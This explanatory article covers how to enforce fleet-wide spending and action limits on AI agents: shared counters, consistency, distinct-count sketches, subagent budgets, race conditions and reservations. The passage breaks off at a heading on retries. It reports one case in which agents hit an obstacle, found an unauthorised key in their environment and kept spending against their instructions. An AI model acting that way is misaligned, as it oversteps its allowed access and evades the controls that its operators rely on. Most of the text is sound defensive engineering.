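# Fleet-wide cumulative limits for AI agents and the cost of enforcing them with shared state

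## Why limits on single agents do not limit the fleet

A fleet-wide cumulative limit is a ceiling on what many copies of an AI agent may do in total over some period, such as the money they pay out in a day or the customer records they change in a week. A limit on one agent is easy to apply because one program can keep the count. A limit on the total is harder because the copies run at the same time, often on different machines, and something has to add up their actions before the next one goes through. Network engineers and database designers worked on this problem long before language models existed, and their solutions have known drawbacks.

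### Agents, instances and enforcement points

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and uses tools to carry it out, for example by querying a database, sending an email or issuing a payment. According to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, companies have moved over the past year from assistants that people guide to autonomous agents that make API calls (requests from one program to another) and adjust live systems. An instance is one running copy of an agent. Any subagent that an agent starts to handle part of its task is also an instance. The fleet is all the instances that one organisation runs under one deployment and one shared limit.

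Suppose a shop runs a fleet of 200 instances that handle complaints, and each can issue refunds of $50. The shop wants the fleet to pay out at most $10,000 a day, which is 200 refunds. On an ordinary day the fleet issues 120 refunds, worth $6,000. But one day something, perhaps a faulty update to the returns policy, misleads all the instances at once, and each issues a refund every ten seconds. The fleet then pays out $1,000 a second and reaches its daily limit in ten seconds.

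A spending limit in an agent's instructions is unreliable because it has to hold every time, and a model only usually follows its instructions. The software company Improvado reported in a blog post that its agents spent $1,768 in one night on a key their prompt had told them not to touch. According to the company, nothing malfunctioned; an agent ran into an obstacle, found a working key in its local environment and carried on with its task. This is one vendor's account of a single night, but the weakness is general. Instructions also cannot enforce a fleet-wide limit, because no instance has a record of what the other 199 have paid out, so even a perfectly obedient model could not work out when to stop.

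The limit therefore belongs in an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action. This may be the server that runs a tool, or a gateway between the agents and their tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway that intercepts each action and evaluates it outside the agent's code. AWS calls it "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but that is true only of traffic that passes through the gateway. An agent with a key that the gateway doesn't control, like the one at Improvado, can bypass it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway that also tracks costs per task, per agent and per user, and ends any task that exceeds its budget.

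A case in the Mandiant report shows how fast an agent can spend. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it in detail. A financial services company had an agent reconciling anomalies in its ledger. The agent met a corrupted null value, the record-formatting tool failed, and the agent went into a loop of attempted corrections. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, over four a second, ran up about $50,000 in charges, and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), published by Help Net Security, reports the same sum. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 budget overruns by agents.

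This loop involved one agent, and a cap on that agent would have stopped it. The case is still evidence about timing, because an alert on the bill would have reached the company long after the loop had ended. On Amazon's cloud, the activity log records a call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). Pydantic's *Spend*, the documentation for a spending control in an agent framework, describes a similar delay in model providers' usage figures, which update only after the requests have gone through.

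*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. In the survey, 21% relied solely on after-the-fact monitoring, such as logs, and had no way to stop an agent in real time. Another 30% used the budget caps or throttles built into their platforms, and 25% had built their own gateways. The 21% is about 22 firms, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The share with only reactive controls differed little by size, at 18% of firms with 10,000 or more employees and 23% of smaller ones. The figures don't show whether a firm's caps apply to each agent or to all of them together, a difference that matters a great deal for a fleet.

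### A full cap each, or an equal share

Two simple schemes need no communication between instances. The shop could cap each instance at the whole limit or at 1/200 of it.

With a cap of $10,000 on each instance, the fleet may pay out $2,000,000 a day. In the burst, every instance issues its 200 permitted refunds in about 33 minutes without failing a check. It is easy to end up with this scheme by accident. Pydantic lets a developer set a budget of $100 a day in one line of code, for example, but by default the counter lives inside the worker process, so twenty workers can spend $2,000 a day in total. The developer has to connect the workers to a shared store to get the $100 total that the code appears to set.

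An equal split gives each instance $50, enough for one refund, so the fleet can never exceed $10,000. But refund requests are not spread evenly across instances. If the 120 refunds of an ordinary day fall on the 200 instances at random, about 90 instances receive at least one, and some receive two or three. The scheme then refuses about 30 refunds, a quarter of the day's total, even though the fleet pays out only about $4,500 of its $10,000.

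A cap between these two extremes does better than either, as the same calculation shows:

| Cap on each instance | Most the fleet can pay out in a day | Refunds refused on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10,000 | about 30 of 120 |
| $100 | $20,000 | about 5 of 120 |
| $150 | $30,000 | fewer than 1 of 120 |
| $10,000 | $2,000,000 | none |

A shop that could survive $30,000 of refunds in a day might reasonably give each of its 200 instances a fixed cap of $150, but this relies on two assumptions. The first is that refunds arrive at random across the instances. If a single instance handles the queue for a defective product, it runs out after three refunds while most of the others sit idle. The second is that the fleet stays at 200. Instances are easy to start, and at 1,000 of them the same cap permits $150,000 a day. Somebody has to recalculate the cap every time the fleet grows and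 whenever instances start subagents with caps of their own.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated this growth with a fleet of purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 and had its own rate limit. The company's limit on total exposure, meaning the loss that would remain after any recovery, was $250,000. Then a supplier's price alert made buying attractive to all the agents at once. With 50 agents, every purchase passed its own check, yet the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. Under the same $250,000 limit, ten agents stayed within it, 200 agents reached 9.7 times the limit, and 1,000 agents reached 48 times.

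These multiples depend on the simulation's assumed demand and should not be used as a forecast for any real fleet. The more useful result is that the total rises in almost exact proportion to the number of agents, as expected when each agent's demand stays the same and nothing connects them. Better checks on single purchases would not change this, because no such check can access the running total.

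*Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes the same dilemma for a provider with ten hosting centres that wants to carry no more than 100 megabits per second for one customer's service. If it sets the limit at 100 in each centre, the total may reach 1,000. With a limit of 10 in each, the customer can use the full 100 only when traffic is split evenly across the ten. The paper proposes limiters that exchange data on how much traffic each receives and adjust their shares of the total limit.

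### Rates and totals

The hosting provider's limit is a rate limit, and the shop's is a cumulative limit. The difference decides how much an error costs.

A common way to apply a rate limit is the token bucket, which refills at a steady rate. Each action takes a token, and if the bucket is empty, the action has to wait or fail. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for its model service, describes token-bucket rate limits alongside a monthly spend cap. A customer who hits a rate limit can try again shortly, but once an organisation reaches the spend cap, its requests fail until the first day of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), on a gateway between a company's users and several model vendors, also separates budgets, which have a window and a threshold, from per-minute limits, which protect the quotas that users share.

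Methods that keep a rate correct on average may be too loose for a total. If the hosting provider carries 110 megabits in one second, it can carry 90 in the next, and the excess has done little harm. But resetting the shop's counter to zero at midnight does not recover an excess refund or undo an email that an agent should not have sent.

A rate limit is a poor substitute for the shop's daily total. To guarantee $10,000 a day by rate alone, the fleet could issue only one refund every 432 seconds, and a customer who complained a minute after somebody else would get nothing. A looser limit of ten refunds a minute for the whole fleet would suit customers much better, but it would allow 14,400 refunds a day, or $720,000. The looser limit is still useful because it gives a person more time to notice a burst, which would use up the day's budget in twenty minutes instead of ten seconds.

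### Two errors and two prices

A design for a fleet-wide limit can fail through overshoot or false refusals. Overshoot is the amount by which the fleet's real total *T* exceeds the limit *L*, or zero if *T* is within the limit. A false refusal occurs when an enforcement point refuses an action of size *a* even though *T* + *a* would not exceed *L*.

Each of the shop's simple schemes prevents one error but does nothing to reduce the other. A cap of $10,000 on each instance causes no false refusals but permits an overshoot of $1,990,000. The equal split permits no overshoot but causes about 30 false refusals on an ordinary day. Any system can avoid false refusals by allowing everything, or overshoot by refusing everything, so a vendor who quotes only one of the two figures reveals very little about a product. Which error is worse depends on the action. A customer may accept a refund a day late,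 while a bank transfer to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

The enforcement points can reduce both errors at once only if they share a count of what the fleet has done. This count, and anything else they must agree on to apply the limit, is the shared enforcement state. Anthropic keeps such a count for each organisation that uses its models. A customer can set workspace limits that add up to more than the organisation's limit, which still applies. This lets a workspace use capacity that the others leave unused.

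Sharing a count adds latency, because an action has to wait while a message travels to the place that holds the count and back. It also reduces availability, the share of time the system can do its work, because an enforcement point that can't reach the count has no sound basis for a decision.

Consistency is the degree to which every reader of shared data gets the same, latest value. Suppose the shop has two gateways and the fleet has paid out $9,950. Under strong consistency, the two gateways behave as if there were only one count. The first allows a refund that brings the count to the $10,000 limit, and the second refuses the next request. If the second gateway works from a copy that is a few seconds old, it allows one more refund, and the total reaches $10,050. That error is small when refunds are infrequent, but in the burst the fleet pays out $1,000 a second, so a copy one second out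 of date can be wrong by $1,000.

Engineering cannot remove the delay entirely, because messages take time to travel. Raghavan and colleagues state that no distributed design can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because a limiter can react to demand at another limiter only after a message about it arrives.

A partition is worse than a delay. It is a network failure that leaves some enforcement points running but unable to reach the shared state. Suppose one cuts off both of the shop's gateways from midday, after 60 refunds, until midnight. If the gateways fail closed, they refuse every refund, and 60 customers go without money that the budget had room for. If they fail open, they allow every refund. That does no harm on an ordinary day, but if the burst comes during the partition, the total can exceed $10,000.

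Mohammadi concludes that enforcing a hard budget across several machines requires coordination on any spending that would break it, and that reconciling the budget only afterwards cannot enforce it. The coordination requirement applies only to spending that would break the budget. A refund made while $9,900 remains is in no danger of breaking the limit by itself, so a design may be able to allow it without coordination.

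## What is counted, and whose actions count together

To decide whether an action fits under the limit, an enforcement point has to turn it into a number and charge that number to an account. The shop's refunds are easy to count because the request states the amount, $50, before any money moves. Model calls, emails and database queries are harder because their size often isn't in the request, and two sensible ways of counting the same action can differ by a factor of a thousand.

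### What a model call costs

Providers charge for model calls by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. The charge depends on how many tokens the model reads and how many it writes, and the number written is not known until the model stops. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts*, a proposal for giving every agent a formal budget, that a token budget can therefore block later calls but cannot prevent the call that exceeds it. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it.

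The price per token also varies. PayPal's gateway, described in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, stores separate prices for input, output, reads from the provider's cache and two kinds of cache write, and some models have another set of prices for long prompts. The cost of a call is the sum of each token count times its price. Some of this information arrives only with the response. According to *Set Up Budgets*, the documentation for Redpanda's gateway, OpenAI sometimes serves a request at a different service tier from the one requested, so the gateway has to read the actual tier from the reply before it can price the call.

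The cost of a whole task is harder to predict than the cost of a single call. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software-repair tasks, four times each. On average, the most expensive run of a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The models consistently underestimated their own token use, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may forecast better, but any charge made before a call is still an estimate.

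Some calls add nothing to a dollar total. Docker's *Budget*, which documents spending caps in the company's agent software, warns that models without price data, such as some that companies run on their own servers, add zero to the cost. Redpanda records a call at $0 if the caller's subscription covers it. A dollar limit can't restrain such calls, so an organisation that makes them needs a second limit in tokens.

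### How many people one message reaches

A limit on send calls only weakly limits how many people a fleet can message. According to AWS's *Service quotas in Amazon SES*, Amazon's email service sets its sending quotas in recipients and allows up to 50 per message. A fleet limited to 1,000 send calls a day could therefore reach 50,000 people through this service.

The number of people an agent can reach under an email limit depends on how the limit counts mailing lists. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) describes a limit on the email that a whole organisation sends to outsiders. Microsoft designed it for human senders, but it is a working example of a fleet-wide message limit. An organisation with *N* paid email licences may send to 500 × *N*^0.7 + 9,500 external recipients in any 24 hours, which comes to 72,446 for 1,000 licences. Microsoft expands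 every mailing list before it counts, so one message to a list of 1,000 outsiders counts as 1,000 recipients. Older Microsoft documentation gives the opposite rule for the limit on single mailboxes, counting a list of 100 people as one recipient. Under that rule, an agent with access to a large list could reach many more people while using little more of its limit.

The organisation-wide limit counts a recipient again each time they are sent a message, so a thousand messages to one customer count the same as one message to each of a thousand customers. This suits agents well, because a fleet can do harm either way. Automatic replies don't count at all. A message counts more than once if it goes to an outside service that adds a signature and sends it back for delivery, because Microsoft wants to stop spammers from posing as such a service. Even if every enforcement point applies the rule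 perfectly, omissions of this kind let a fleet exceed the intended limit, and double counts block messages that should be allowed. By late 2025 Microsoft had begun enforcing the limit for organisations with up to 500 licences and had paused the rollout to larger ones.

### Records read, and different records read

One database query can return a million customer records, so a limit on queries does little to limit data. Facebook's *How We Combat Scraping* (2021) separates rate limits, which cap interactions, from data limits, which cap how much data a person can obtain. The company's two tools for outside researchers use both. According to Meta's *Rate limiting and query budgeting*, each researcher has a limit on queries per minute and a "query budget" of records over seven days. The tools have separate rate limits but share one query budget, so a researcher can't get extra records by switching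 between them.

With a query, unlike a model call, the enforcement point can hold back the result, count the rows and refuse to release more than the budget allows. A database can also count the rows a change affects before making the change permanent.

The organisation still has to choose between counting total reads and counting distinct records. If each of the shop's 200 instances reads the same 1,000 customer records, the fleet has made 200,000 reads of only 1,000 distinct records. Total reads are the better measure of database load, and distinct records of exposure, since reading one customer's address fifty times still exposes only one customer.

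Distinct counts are harder to share because they can't simply be added together. If 200 instances each report 1,000 distinct customers, the fleet's total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 200,000, depending on how much their customers overlap. To find the total, the enforcement points have to compare the records' identities. They can keep one shared list of every identifier seen, which for a single limit is often small enough to store. A million eight-byte identifiers take 8 megabytes. But the list grows with the data, and an organisation may want a separate count for every table, team and day. A sketch, a small summary of a data set that gives approximate answers, takes far less space.

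### How a HyperLogLog sketch counts

Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, in *HyperLogLog*, describe the sketch that has become the standard choice for counting distinct items. It consists of *m* small numbers, the registers, where *m* is a power of two, and it processes each record in three steps:

1. A hash function turns the record's identifier into a string of bits that looks random. The same identifier always produces the same string.
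2. The first few bits of the string select one of the *m* registers.
3. The program finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits. If this position is higher than the value in the register, it replaces that value.

High positions are rare. The first 1 falls in tenth place for only one string in 1,024, so a register with the value 10 has probably received something like a thousand different records. One register gives a very rough guess, and the method combines all of them in the estimate

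*E* = *α* × *m*² / (2^−*M*₁ + 2^−*M*₂ + … + 2^−*M*ₘ),

where *M*₁ to *M*ₘ are the register values and *α*, about 0.72 for large *m*, corrects a bias. A repeated record has no effect, because it selects the same register with the same position as before.

Sketches are useful for a fleet because they can be merged. Each instance, or each gateway, keeps its own sketch, and a program merges two sketches by keeping the larger value for each register. The result is identical to the sketch a single counter would have built from all the records, so a customer whose record 50 instances have read still counts once. This works only if all the sketches use the same hash function and number of registers. Karppa and Pagh (2022) note that some newer methods may need less space for the same accuracy but produce sketches that can't be merged, which makes them unsuitable here.

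With *m* registers, the standard error of the estimate is 1.04/√*m*. For 2,048 registers, this is about 2.3%, and the sketch takes up 1.5 kilobytes. Suppose the shop allows its fleet to read 1,000,000 distinct customer records. At that limit, the standard error is about 23,000 records, and about 95% of estimates fall within 46,000 of the true count. If the enforcement point stops the fleet when the estimate reaches 954,000, the fleet has about a one in 40 chance of exceeding the limit, but it will typically stop with about 46,000 permitted records unread. Halving this margin without raising the risk takes four times as many registers.

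The error formula assumes that nobody chooses records to mislead the sketch. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) presents an attack that uses a sketch's answers to a batch of queries to construct a set of items whose number the sketch overestimates or underestimates by 40%. An enforcement point that relies on a sketch should therefore hide the estimates from the agents.

### Which account to charge

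A fleet-wide limit works only if every action counts toward the same total, whichever instance took it. This is difficult with agents because their identities are easy to create and often last only minutes. If the counter is tied to an instance's identifier, a restarted instance begins at zero. With a cap of $150 per instance, the most the shop could lose in a day would double to $60,000 if every instance restarted once. Redpanda avoids this by tying the count to the agent's name, so an agent keeps its count if someone deletes it and recreates it under the same name.

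Using multiple keys or regions can also split one account's usage into separate counts. Amazon's email quotas apply separately in each cloud region, according to AWS, so a fleet that sends from two regions has two quotas. PayPal's gateway prevents the equivalent problem with model vendors by never giving clients the vendors' keys. Clients present an internal credential, and the gateway fetches the vendor's key itself.

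The caller also shouldn't be able to choose which account is charged, since it could pick one with money left. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes how a platform that calls PayPal's gateway for a user must present a signed token derived from that user's company login. The platform can add labels for bookkeeping, but these never increase a quota.

None of this helps with actions that bypass the enforcement point, as Improvado's agents did with the key they found. Redpanda's budgets also leave out safety checks that run on Amazon's Bedrock service, because AWS bills the customer directly for them. A tool that calls a model with its own key would create a similar gap. The most reliable remedy is to give the enforcement point the only credential that works. In the shop, one refund service would hold the only key to the payment provider, so every instance would have to go through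 that service. The shop can also compare its own count with the provider's statement to detect refunds that bypassed the counter, but only after the money has been paid out.

### Budgets for subagents

An instance that starts subagents creates new identities by design, so there must be a rule for which balances their actions reduce. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime system for agents that can start child processes, charges every action to the process that took it and to each of its ancestors. In the shop example, the fleet might have $10,000, one of its instances $500, and a subagent started by that instance $100. When the subagent issues a $50 refund, all three balances fall by $50. However many subagents the instance starts, together they can't spend more than its $500.

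If somebody starts a new process from a saved state, Zhang's runtime reserves the copy's budget from its current parent, so copying an agent doesn't copy its allowance. It counts things like calls, bytes and processor time, but Zhang warns that the runtime's figures for model calls don't match a provider's bill. The method can limit a fleet's total only if the agents have a common ancestor, whose balance then changes with every action in the fleet. Two hundred instances that start independently have 200 separate totals.

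Ye and Tan make the check earlier, when a parent hands out budgets. Their rule is that the budgets of the children must not add up to more than the parent's:

*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ ≤ *R*(parent).

An instance with $500 may give three subagents $200, $200 and $100, but not $200 each. It can divide the money equally, in proportion to the expected work, or according to what the subagents request. The proposal recommends holding back 10–15% for surprises. The subagents can then spend without accessing the parent's balance. Unspent money becomes available to others only when the subagent holding it finishes.

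In a test on 50 research topics, three agents worked one after another under a joint budget of 100,000 tokens, and Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule. But the rule limits only the budgets a parent hands out, and the agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 was in this test. If the three budgets had added up to the full 100,000 and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the total would have been 116,000. Agents stay within their budgets only if something can stop each action before it goes over. That is possible for refunds, whose amounts are known, and much harder for model calls. Because the three agents took turns, the test also provides no evidence about many instances drawing on one budget at once.

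### PayPal's counters

A hierarchy settles which actions count together when the agents start. PayPal's gateway leaves the question open until it checks a request. It keeps one small counter, *c*(*u*, *m*, *ω*), for each user *u*, model *m* and time window *ω*, where a window is a particular day, week or month. A budget is then an instruction to add up some of these counters, or what *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* calls a view. For a budget with threshold *θ* that covers a set of models *S*, the share that user *u* has used up at time *t* is

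*ρ*(*u*, *t*) = (1/*θ*) × Σ *c*(*u*, *m*, *ω*(*t*)), summed over the models *m* in *S*.

If the budget is set to block, the gateway refuses calls to the models in *S* once *ρ* reaches 1.

Suppose a developer has spent $30 this month on a vendor's small model and $50 on its large one. Under a monthly budget of $100 for that vendor, *ρ* is 0.8. On the 20th, an administrator adds a monthly budget of $40 for large models. The developer's *ρ* under the new rule is immediately 1.25, so the gateway refuses the next call to the large model but still allows calls to the small one. Nobody has to create a counter or copy old data, because the $50 is already on record. A later price change doesn't alter that $50, because the counters hold dollars at the price that applied when each call finished.

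A new rule can cut people off the moment it takes effect, so PayPal first runs new rules in a shadow mode, in which the gateway calculates each budget's use without refusing anything.

The formula sums over models, not users, so these budgets limit individuals. A cap of $100 per month for each of PayPal's 12,000 developers would permit $1.2 million per month in total. A company-wide total could be computed from the counters, but adding up thousands of them on every request would be slow. The workflow budget is the one kind of PayPal budget that combines different people's spending. It caps the total for all users of one workflow, has its own counters, and applies on top of the personal limits.

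### What product budgets add together

Product documentation uses words like "shared", "global" and "default" for budgets with very different scopes. In Docker's software, all the agents in a session, including subagents, share one budget, so starting more subagents doesn't raise the limit. But each new session gets its own budget, so 200 instances in 200 sessions have 200 budgets.

Redpanda's default budget gives each agent its own pool, so whether it limits a fleet as a whole depends on how the organisation registers its agents. A fleet of 200 instances shares one pool if they all call the gateway under one agent name, but has 200 pools if each instance has its own name. *Global Limits*, from the documentation of the networking company NetBird, describes caps that are global in the sense that they apply across every policy and model provider. These caps are set per user or per group, so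 only a group cap can cover the whole fleet with one total.

Snowflake's *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets* describes two budgets for agents that run on the company's data platform, each with a shared total. One covers all use of an agent, and the other covers all users with a certain tag, such as one for the finance department.

| Budget | Whose spending it adds together | Most that 200 instances can spend under a limit of 100 |
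|---|---|---|
| Docker | Agents in one session | 20,000 with one session each, and more with each new session |
| Redpanda, default | Calls under one agent name | 20,000 with separate names, 100 with one name |
| NetBird, per user | Calls by one user | 20,000 with a separate user for each instance |
| NetBird, per group | Calls by one group | 100 if all instances are in the group |
| Snowflake, whole agent | All use of the agent | 100, plus spending before enforcement |
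| Snowflake, user tag | All users with the tag | 100 if all users have the tag, plus spending before enforcement |

The last column leaves out the overshoot from calls already under way. Snowflake's budgets have the most clearly fleet-wide scope of the limits in the table, but they are slow. Snowflake enforces a budget within eight hours of the fleet exceeding it, or within two if the customer turns on a low-latency option. A refund limit with a two-hour delay would let the shop's burst pay out another $7.2 million. An administrator must also tag each user individually, and a tag change can take up to eight hours to reach the budget, so an instance that runs under a new user may spend outside the budget until then.

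All of these budgets measure the use of models or of the vendor's platform, so none of them would count the shop's refunds. An agent can refund $50 with a model call that costs a few cents. The shop needs a separate counter in its refund service that every refund has to pass before the payment provider receives the instruction.

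## Checking and spending without a race

Once the shop's refund service holds the only key to the payment provider, it can refuse any refund that would break the $10,000 limit. A simple program reads the total paid so far, checks that a $50 refund fits within the limit, pays it, and then adds $50 to the total. This works when the program handles one request at a time, but with many requests at once it can pay out almost twice the limit.

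Suppose the fleet has paid out $9,500, which leaves room for ten more refunds, and all 200 instances request one at the same moment. The service reads the total 200 times before it records any of the new payments. Every reading is correct, and every check passes because one more refund would bring the total to $9,550, which is within the limit. The service then pays all 200 refunds, and the total reaches $19,500.

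Programmers call this a check-then-act race, because other operations can change the total between the check and the action. In *Your AI Agent Budget Check Has a Race Condition*, Mavashev describes the same race with model calls, where ten workers each find $5 left in the budget and all ten proceed. Mavashev develops a budget service for agents and so has a product to promote, but the race is an old and well-understood bug.

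The possible overshoot depends on how many actions are in flight, meaning they have passed the check but are not yet included in the total. If at most *n* refunds of size *a* can be in flight at once, the overshoot is at most (*n* − 1) × *a*. When the last refund passes its check, the recorded total is at most *L* − *a*, where *L* is the limit, and at most *n* refunds, including that one, are missing from the record. The real total is therefore at most *L* − *a* + *n* × *a*. With up to 200 refunds of $50 in flight, the overshoot is at most $9,950.

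In the shop's burst, the instances together start 20 refunds a second. If each refund takes one second from check to record, about 20 are in flight at any time, and the overshoot is about $950. If the payment provider slows down and each refund takes ten seconds, all 200 instances have a refund in flight and the overshoot grows tenfold, even though the shop's own software hasn't changed.

### Recording the cost after a model call

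Budget software for model calls often allows this race by recording the cost of a call only once the response arrives. liter-llm, a library for calling models, has a "hard" budget mode that refuses requests once recorded spending reaches the limit. Its documentation describes this mode as best-effort under concurrent load, since requests already in flight may together exceed the limit. LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and models, has a similar gap. According to its documentation, *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the request that takes a key over its budget succeeds, and later requests fail.

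car_multi, a library for coordinating groups of agents, has both a loose limit and an exact one. The loose one applies to tokens and dollars. Before starting an agent, the library compares the totals recorded so far with their limits, but these totals rise only when an agent finishes and reports its use. In a parallel batch, all the checks run before any agent has reported, so the whole batch starts and can exceed the limits. The developers document this overshoot as "bounded by in-flight work" and warn against adding a lock to prevent it. An agent that fails reports nothing, so the totals also omit whatever it spent.

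The same library limits the number of agents exactly, because it checks and raises the count in one indivisible step. In the library's test, 16 threads make 1,600 attempts to start an agent under a limit of 50, and exactly 50 succeed. This works because starting an agent always adds one to the count, whereas the number of tokens to add isn't known in advance.

Khan tested five existing controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of two cents. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and two tracked dollars but checked only after each call. The agent exceeded the budget under all five controls in all 30 runs. Khan had turned off the random variation in the model's output, so the runs were close to one run repeated 30 times. They show how the controls work but don't measure how often real users exceed a budget.

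Khan's catalogue of 63 overruns has a similar limitation. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, each with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The search produced 110 relevant entries: 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers had acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features, and five borderline cases. A second rater largely agreed with the classification (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

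The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not what share of agents have them, because Khan looked for failures. In a separate sample of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without budget-related search terms, Khan found similar issues in 12, although only one person classified them.

Retry loops are the largest group in the catalogue, with 27 entries. In another 11, an agent hands work to several subagents, and the race between concurrent checks appears in this group. These counts are rough because the two raters agreed only moderately on causes, but many of the reported overruns seem to need only one agent. The race matters more as more instances share a budget, because the possible overshoot grows with the number of actions in flight.

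### Reserve, act, settle

The remedy is to set the money aside before acting. The enforcement point keeps two figures: *S*, the amount already settled, and *H*, the amount held for actions that are under way. It handles each action in these steps:

1. **Estimate.** Work out *e*, the most that the action can cost.
2. **Reserve.** In one indivisible step, check whether *S* + *H* + *e* ≤ *L* and, if so, add *e* to *H*. Otherwise, refuse the action.
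3. **Act.** Record that the action is about to begin, then carry it out.
4. **Settle.** Subtract *e* from *H* and add the actual cost, *c*, to *S*.
5. **Release.** If the action certainly did not happen, subtract *e* from *H* and add nothing to *S*.

"Indivisible", or atomic, means that no other request can read or change the figures between the check and the update. A lock can ensure this, as can a single database command that raises *H* only if the result stays within the limit.

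With these steps, *S* + *H* never exceeds *L*, because the service reserves an amount only if it fits, settlement replaces *e* with a cost that is no larger, and a release lowers the sum. The fleet's real total cannot exceed *S* + *H*, since *H* already includes the full cost of every action under way. The fleet therefore stays within *L* as long as every action passes through the enforcement point and none costs more than its estimate. When the 200 instances arrive with $9,500 settled, the first ten reserve the remaining $500 and the service refuses the other 190.

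Reservations can still cause false refusals. Suppose the payment provider rejects one of the ten refunds because the customer's card has expired. The service releases the $50, but it has already refused 190 requests, and none of those customers can get the money unless an instance retries. A service can reduce false refusals by making requests wait briefly when the budget is fully reserved but not yet fully spent.

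Wang (2026) describes *AESP*, a payment protocol for agents in which the program that signs payments checks the daily, weekly and monthly limits and reserves the amount in each before handling another request. Wang added this step so that concurrent requests could not all pass against the same remaining budget.

The enforcement point must also reject negative amounts. With *e* = −$50, the check in step 2 passes and *H* falls, so the budget appears to have more room than it does. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, accepted negative amounts when one agent handed part of its budget to another, so the handover could increase the first agent's own allowance. The next version fixed this bug.

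Khan tested reservations with three subagents that ran at the same time under one budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each subagent made one model call costing 23 units. Without a lock, all three checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so they spent 69 units and exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. With a lock and a reservation before each call, they stayed within the budget in all 30 runs.

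However, the locked version allowed only one call per run. Each call was estimated to use 31 units, so two reservations would have needed 62 units, and only 60 were available. Reserving removed the overshoot, but the high estimate meant that a second call was refused even though the two calls together would have used only 46 units.

Khan also wrote a version in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects programs that try to use certain values twice. Khan made the budget one of these values, so a program in which two subagents spend the same budget does not compile. This version had no overshoot either. It divided the budget into three equal shares and refused all three calls because each share of 20 units was below the estimate of 31. With a budget of 100 units, all three went ahead. The compiler protects a programmer who forgets the lock, but only within one running program.

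### The price of a safe estimate

For the shop's refunds, the estimate and the cost are both $50. For a model call, the enforcement point needs an upper bound on the tokens the model will read and write. It can limit the output by setting a maximum in the request. *Concordat* sets this maximum to the number of tokens left in the agent's budget. If two instances sharing a budget did this at the same time, each could use all the remaining tokens, so a fleet has to reserve the tokens as well.

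The size of the input is hard to calculate exactly because each provider divides text into tokens in its own way. Khan's default method for Anthropic's models counts the bytes in the request and doubles the resulting estimate. The doubling is there because the plain byte count came out too low by a factor of up to 1.88 on requests with complicated tool descriptions. Khan compared this method with two others:

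| Method | Amount reserved, relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte count with a fixed margin | typically 4–6 times; 6.2 on average, with a median of 2.5 | negligible |
| Byte count with an adaptive margin | median of 2.1 | negligible |
| Exact token count | about 1.0–1.1 times | 0.9–1.7 seconds |

A high estimate limits how many calls can run at once when the budget is getting low, but it doesn't use up the budget, because settlement returns the surplus. Suppose the shop also limits its fleet to $100 a day on model calls, each call costs $0.05, and all 200 instances are making one. If each instance reserves six times the cost, the fleet reserves $60 for calls that will cost $10, and refusals begin once it has spent $40, instead of $90 with exact estimates. The fleet can still spend most of the remaining money, but only by running fewer calls at a time.

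An exact count avoids this but delays every call by about a second or more, which adds up to a long delay for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. A sensible compromise is to use the rough estimate while the budget has plenty of room and run the exact count only when the estimate no longer fits within it.

Reasoning models can break the upper bound. Before they answer, they generate reasoning tokens, which the user pays for but may never see. Khan reports that the usual maximum on output does not cover these tokens, and that they can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible answer. A call estimated at 1,000 output tokens could then be billed for tens of thousands. When the actual cost *c* exceeds the estimate *e*, the proof that the total stays within the limit no longer holds.

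Some providers offer a separate limit on reasoning tokens. An enforcement point can restore the bound by setting this limit and reserving its full cost every time. This raises the estimate even further, and Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on tasks with a lot of reasoning. No separate allowance is needed if a provider's output maximum already includes reasoning tokens, so it is worth checking what each maximum covers.

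Settlement relies on the usage that the provider reports, so sessions can exceed their budgets if the provider reports too little. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of what it billed, and 666 of them exceeded their budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its budget, by 138% on average. Comparing the count with the bill after every three calls reduced the average excess in that case to 23%. A smaller version of this problem arises whenever a program cancels a response partway through, because the final usage report may never arrive. If it doesn't, the safe choice is to charge the full reservation.

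### Retries

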